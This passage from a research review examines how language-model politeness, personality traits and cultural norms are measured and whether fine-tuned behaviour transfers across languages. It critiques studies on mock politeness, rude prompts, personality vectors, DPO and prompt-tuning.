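Without definitions or examples in the prompt, the models' accuracy ranged from 72% to 86%. Kimi K2, the only model whose errors the team analysed closely, sometimes mistook mock politeness for real politeness, but did so less often when the prompt defined the terms. Adding one example of each category raised Qwen-Turbo's score from 78% to 87% but lowered GPT-5.1's from 81% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models outperform American ones, but GPT-5.1 was the only American model they tested, and it scored higher than both Qwen models when the prompt had no definitions or examples.

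Mock politeness matters for measuring output too, because a classifier that counts honorifics would rate the remark to the late friend as very polite.

A model's reaction to a polite or rude user is a separate matter from the politeness of its own output. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) sent five models prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from friendly to insulting. Some prompts opened a conversation and others followed polite or rude exchanges. They scored 22,500 replies on eight measures, including coherence, grammar, conciseness and readability. They conclude that models respond best to courteous or direct prompts in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

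The team's statistical tests support only part of this. In Spanish, the tone of the prompt had a reliable effect, and replies to challenging prompts such as "Seriously? You don't already know...?" scored 0.068 higher than replies to friendly ones on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, only the earlier conversation had a reliable effect, and replies scored 0.030 higher after polite exchanges than after rude ones. In Hindi, neither factor had a reliable effect. The scores don't show whether the models themselves became more polite or direct, but they do give experimenters a reason to keep the user's tone constant when comparing a model before and after training.

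### Sources of error

Researchers often make a test multilingual by translating its scenarios, but this can change the situation. An invitation to an evening event with the boss may be harder to refuse in Tokyo than in Boston, so the same words can describe a larger imposition. Native speakers should therefore rate the power, distance and imposition in each scenario before anyone uses it. They should also check that the wording is natural. Mehta and colleagues did this for their rude prompts, and annotators confirmed that the Hindi and Spanish versions sounded like everyday rudeness rather than translated English insults.

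Translating a prompt can also hint at how formal the reply should be. A translator who puts "You need to ask your professor for an extension" into Japanese has to choose a verb form, and the model may copy its level of formality. Writing every scenario in the same neutral style and explicitly stating the relationship between speaker and listener would reduce this risk.

Automatic scores can apply English norms to other languages. In the study of rude prompts, two of the eight measures came from the Flesch formula, whose constants suit English, and a grammar classifier trained on English sentences. Spanish words tend to have more syllables than English ones, so the formula rates ordinary Spanish as harder to read. Mehta and colleagues attribute the lower scores in Hindi and Spanish to the models' bias towards English, but the measures could have produced some of the gap. Comparing replies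 only with others in the same language avoids this problem.

Judge models need to be checked separately in each language. In the honorifics study, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 93% of the time in Hindi and 85% in Bengali, but Cohen's kappa was 0.78 in Hindi and only 0.47 in Bengali, so much more of the Bengali agreement could be chance. Simple rules can help where grammar clearly marks politeness distinctions, as they did in Korean. But no rule about endings would have caught the replies in the Persian taarof tests that were courteous but wrong for the situation, so a judge also has to assess what the speaker does.

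Any standard based on only a few raters is imprecise. The standard error of an average rating is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of opinion and $n$ the number of raters, so it is $0.58\sigma$ with 3 raters and $0.14\sigma$ with 50. A second coder for the Japanese emails would also have shown how much the labels depended on one person's judgement. Adding raters doesn't remove real disagreement, so researchers should report the spread as well as the average.

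That spread may include several norms. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that nationality is an imperfect stand-in for culture, and a shared language is no better. Because "quite" has the two readings that Machino and colleagues compared, a test of "English" politeness that pools British and American raters could count a normal British reply as an error. Experimenters should record where raters come from, their age and the setting they imagine, and compare the model with the group it is meant to address. For an adapter meant for offices in Osaka, people who work there are a better standard than Japanese speakers in general.

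## Does a norm trained in one language appear in the others?

Testing a fine-tuned model in a language absent from its training examples can help show whether it has learned a new norm or only new wording. Suppose an adapter has been trained on English examples to soften requests to managers. If it has only made English formulas such as "would you mind" more likely, the model's Korean requests should hardly change, because Korean speakers soften requests with different words. But if it has changed something the model uses in every language, such as how much a listener's power affects the choice of politeness strategy, the model's Korean requests to managers should become softer too.

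### Measuring transfer

An experimenter could fit the equation for directness in both languages, before and after training, and divide the change in the Korean slope for power by the change in the English one:

$$T = \frac{b_P^{\text{Korean, after}} - b_P^{\text{Korean, before}}}{b_P^{\text{English, after}} - b_P^{\text{English, before}}}.$$

If the English slope goes from −0.5 to −1.5 and the Korean slope goes from −1.0 to −1.4, $T$ is 0.4, so 40% of the change has carried over. The same ratio for the intercepts measures how much of a shift in the default has carried over. The outcome has to be the strategy used in each request, not a count of polite markers.

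A value near 0 may mean that the change was shallow, but it may also mean that the model writes Korean too poorly to show the change, or that it was already so indirect with Korean managers that training had nothing left to change. A value near 1 may reflect a deep change or just a crude habit, such as giving very short answers, that spread to every language.

Full transfer can also be undesirable. An adapter trained on informal American emails might make a model as casual with a director as with a colleague, and in Korean that could mean addressing the director in the style used between close friends. The gains from Persian prompts in the taarof experiment also suggest that models follow some norms better in the language those norms come from, and an English adapter could weaken a norm that the model already followed correctly. Experimenters should compare the model's Korean requests with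 those of Korean speakers as well as calculating $T$.

### Personality training in Korean and Chinese

The clearest test of transfer concerns personality. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, moved traits from English training into Korean and Chinese models in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten sets of 10,000 English dialogues. Each set showed a high or low level of one of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism.
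2. They subtracted the original model's weights from those of each trained model. The difference, $\phi_p$, is a personality vector. Unlike a persona vector, it is a change to the weights.
3. They took a Korean and a Chinese model that other developers had built from the same Llama, and added each personality vector. For Korean the formula was $\theta = \theta_{\text{Llama}} + 0.6\,\phi_{\text{Korean}} + 1.4\,\phi_p$, where $\phi_{\text{Korean}}$ is the Korean model's own difference from Llama.
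4. Each merged model answered the questions of a 44-item personality questionnaire in its own words, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. The Korean model received a Korean version.

Sun and colleagues appear to have updated all the weights. An adapter's product $BA$ is also a weight difference, though, so an experimenter could add it to another model in the same way. The table gives the scores with the low-trait vector and with the high-trait vector. For Korean and Chinese, the middle number is the score with neither vector.

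| Trait | English: low, high | Korean: low, none, high | Chinese: low, none, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06, 5.00 | 3.10, 4.46, 4.60 | 3.20, 3.32, 4.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02, 4.89 | 2.38, 4.00, 3.38 | 2.11, 3.20, 4.67 |
| Extraversion | 1.95, 4.48 | 3.00, 3.15, 4.44 | 2.13, 2.25, 3.75 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33, 4.69 | 2.56, 3.89, 4.33 | 2.22, 3.11, 4.22 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20, 4.38 | 2.25, 2.58, 3.13 | 2.00, 1.43, 4.00 |

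In Korean and Chinese, 18 of the 20 scores moved in the intended direction. The exceptions were high conscientiousness in Korean, which lowered the score, and low neuroticism in Chinese, which raised it. The vectors seem to share some content besides their traits, so merging may have had side effects unrelated to the trait. When the team subtracted the low-agreeableness vector from the English model, agreeableness should have risen, but it fell from 4.24 to 3.60. Scores for the other four traits also fell when they should have risen.

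Comparing the high vector with the low one largely cancels that shared content. The average gap between them was 2.78 points in English, 1.32 in Korean and 1.98 in Chinese, so 47% of the English effect appeared in Korean and 71% in Chinese. These percentages probably overstate the transfer, because the Korean merge used the personality vectors at 1.4 times their original strength. For agreeableness, the trait closest to politeness, the gaps were 3.36 in English, 1.77 in Korean and 2.00 in Chinese.

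Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode underlying traits rather than expressions specific to one language. Their results support this for how a model describes itself, but such descriptions are a weak guide to how it treats other people. They report an analysis of the wording of self-introductions, including polite words, for English but not for Korean or Chinese. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings on a sample of 400 answers, but they give no separate figures for Korean or Chinese. A single score for each trait also can't show a change in how the model weighs context.

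### Short replies in seven languages

Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, tried to turn Llama 3.1 8B into a coach that answers excuses with short questions. When a user wrote "I'll start exercising on Monday", the trained model replied "How many days?" Malíčková trained a rank-16 adapter, first with SFT on 1,458 message-reply pairs and then with DPO on 440 preference pairs, in which a brief question was preferred to a long, compliant reply. The table shows the results for ten scenarios in each language.

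| Language | Replies ending in a question | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 4.1 |
| English | 30% | 4.8 |
| French | 20% | 5.3 |
| Italian | 10% | 5.1 |
| Slovak (source) | 0% | 3.2 |
| German | 0% | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0% | 5.8 |

Replies were short in every language, whereas the original model's replies had averaged more than 18 words. The adapter may simply have learned to produce the end-of-reply token early. A chat model uses the same token in every language, so this would shorten replies in all of them. Such a crude habit can transfer fully without being a norm.

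Malíčková argues that DPO separated the questioning behaviour from the syntax of the training language, and attributes the behaviour's absence in some languages to the model's vocabulary, which splits their words into many fragments. Malíčková doesn't test this second explanation, and the results don't fit it well. Slovak was the source language, so the absence of questions in Slovak can't be a failure of transfer. Portuguese is closely related to Spanish, yet the two are at opposite ends of the table. Malíčková also describes the training data as Slovak in one place and multilingual in others, so it is unclear which languages were new to the adapter.

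Ten scenarios are too few to rank the languages. A model that produces a question in 31% of its replies still has about a 2.5% chance of producing none in ten, so the true Slovak rate could be close to the English result. The methods section specifies 18 scenarios per language, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In a later experiment that counted a question anywhere in a longer exchange, German rose from 0% to about 48%, while French fell from 20% to 12.5%. The more lenient count can explain why German rose, but not why French fell.

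It is also doubtful that DPO taught the model to ask more questions. After SFT alone, replies averaged 95 words and 21.4% of them contained a question. After DPO, replies averaged about three words, and the share containing a question ranged from 12% to 32% across five types of scenario, with a simple average of 21.6%. Malíčková treats the gap between crisis scenarios (12%) and excuses (32%) as evidence that the model had learned when not to ask, but with about 25 scenarios of each type, the gap could be due to chance. In one published example, the trained model replied "Who and what?" to a user who feels like a burden to everyone.

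### Preferences and refusals

The effects of preference training have also carried over to new languages, but the studies mostly measured the quality of answers, not their tone. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained LoRA adapters for EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual instruct model, in seven European languages. The model wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and a reward model trained only on English preferences scored them. The team then used DPO to favour the best reply over one that scored well below average. For comparison, they used SFT on translated replies from an existing dataset and SFT on the model's own best replies. The table shows how average scores on tests such as reading comprehension and general knowledge changed in three languages absent from the adapters' training data.

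| Training | Norwegian | Portuguese | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on translated replies | −5.7 | −8.2 | −5.2 |
| SFT on the model's own best replies | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| DPO on the model's own replies | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

DPO did best, but its gains are very small. Most of its advantage over the first kind of SFT seems to come from the training replies rather than the objective, because SFT on the model's own replies did almost no harm. The new languages are also close relatives of Danish and Spanish, which were in the training data. But on open-ended prompts, a judge model also preferred the DPO version's answers in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, none of which were in the training data.

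For politeness, losses in language ability matter more than gains, because an experimenter could mistake them for a norm that failed to transfer. For example, an adapter trained on translated emails could damage a model's Norwegian. A test of general ability in the second language would help to distinguish such damage from failed transfer.

Preferences learned in English can also help a model judge replies in other languages. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested this on three sets of forum answers, machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. It reports that reward models trained on English preferences picked the preferred answer 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 51% to 60% for the untrained language model. The average gain across the nine tests was about 6 percentage points, but there was no gain on the Korean science answers.

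Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, scored replies in other languages by how far English DPO had shifted the model's log-probability for each one, the quantity $\Delta(y)$ in the DPO loss. They used these scores to choose pairs for further DPO in those languages, so the transfer they report came partly from new training.

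An experimenter could use their score to test a politeness adapter with little effort, by taking a soft and a blunt version of the same Korean request and calculating $\Delta(\text{soft}) - \Delta(\text{blunt})$, once with a manager as the listener and once with a friend. If the English adapter has made power matter more in Korean, the result should be larger for the manager. The model wouldn't have to write any Korean, so the test could reveal a preference that its replies don't yet show.

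Transfer can also depend on the source language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that directions for refusing harmful requests transferred broadly from languages in which the model was at least partly safety-aligned, but not from those in which it was strongly misaligned.

### Learning one culture or learning the test

Training on one culture might also improve a model's knowledge of others. Le Bellier (2026) tested this in *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues* with multiple-choice questions about everyday life in six countries, such as which snack is common for preschool children in Spain. The three wrong options came from other countries. All the questions were in English, so the study tests transfer between cultures, not languages.

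Le Bellier froze OLMo 7B's weights and trained soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that the model processes along with the question. Prompt-tuning adds them only at the input, and prefix-tuning adds them at every layer. The gains below are averages in percentage points.

| Method | Share of parameters trained | Gain on the same country | Gain on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-tuning | 0.001% | 11 | under 1 |
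| Prefix-tuning | 0.98% | 12 | 5 |

With prefix-tuning, training on any one country raised the average score on every other country. Le Bellier suggests that the model became more sensitive to cultural information in general, but it might only have learned to answer multiple-choice questions. To check, she trained soft prompts on the same questions without the country names. Accuracy on the six countries fell to between 42% and 54%, below the original model's 55% to 74%, so she concludes that learning the question format can't explain the gains.

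This control is weaker than it looks. Without a country, "What is a common snack for preschool kids?" has four reasonable answers, and the one marked correct is arbitrary. Training on such questions teaches a model to guess, which could easily cancel any benefit from learning the format. Le Bellier also ran the control only with prompt-tuning, which had produced almost no gain on other countries, so there was little for the control to explain. A better control would use prefix-tuning on ordinary multiple-choice science questions.

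A third possibility is that prefix-tuning taught the model to make more use of the country named in the question. That would help with every country without adding any cultural knowledge. It would also resemble a change in context weighting, since the model could already recognise that feature of the situation.

### Naming a speaker or using the language

Won and Hu (2026) show in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* that telling a model to answer in English as a Korean speaker is a poor substitute for having it answer in Korean when testing an English adapter's effect on Korean norms. They gave eight models 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, on subjects such as a father-in-law who enters the house unannounced. For each of 12 languages, the models either answered in English as a native speaker of that language or answered a translated question in that language.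 The researchers then had the native-language answers translated into English for scoring.

The models also had to choose one of three courses of action. Confrontation meant raising the problem directly with the person or an authority, redirection meant taking a less direct route such as mediation, and disengagement meant reducing contact.

| How the model answered | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
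|---|---|---|---|
| In English, with no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In English, as a native speaker | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the native language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Giving the model a native-speaker persona reduced confrontation by 1.8 points, about a third of the effect of using the language itself. The persona answers contained more positive and friendly words, but GPT-4o rated them as less attentive to the other person's feelings and less concrete. In one example, a boyfriend keeps saying "I didn't mean to". An answer written in Korean includes the hope that he won't hear the feedback as an attack, while the Korean-persona answer includes the warning that "we're not solving anything".

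Some of the difference in style could come from translation or length. The main differences persisted when Won and Hu kept only the questions that translated best. But in both of their longer examples, the native-language answer is also longer than the other. The study has no answers from native speakers, so it can't show which method comes closer to what people would advise.

These results show that changing the language alone can change a model's advice, though they aren't direct evidence about adapters because no fine-tuning took place. Comparing an adapted model's Korean replies with the original model's English ones would therefore mix the effect of the adapter with the effect of the language. Both models have to answer in both languages, as the formula for $T$ requires.

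### Which features travel best

Reply length has carried over between languages most consistently, although the evidence comes from one weak study. Broad traits such as agreeableness carry over less consistently, with roughly half to two thirds of the English effect appearing in the Korean and Chinese questionnaires. General preferences for better answers carry over more weakly. The habit of asking questions varied so much between languages that it is uncertain whether it transfers.

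The features near the top of this list need little adjustment to the language or the listener. A model can stop early or describe itself as friendly in the same way in any language. To soften a request to a Korean manager, it has to choose a verb ending and judge whether a hint would be welcome, and it can't learn either from English examples. An adapter trained on English requests is therefore more likely to make a model gentler in Korean overall than to help it recognize which Korean listeners it should treat with more care.
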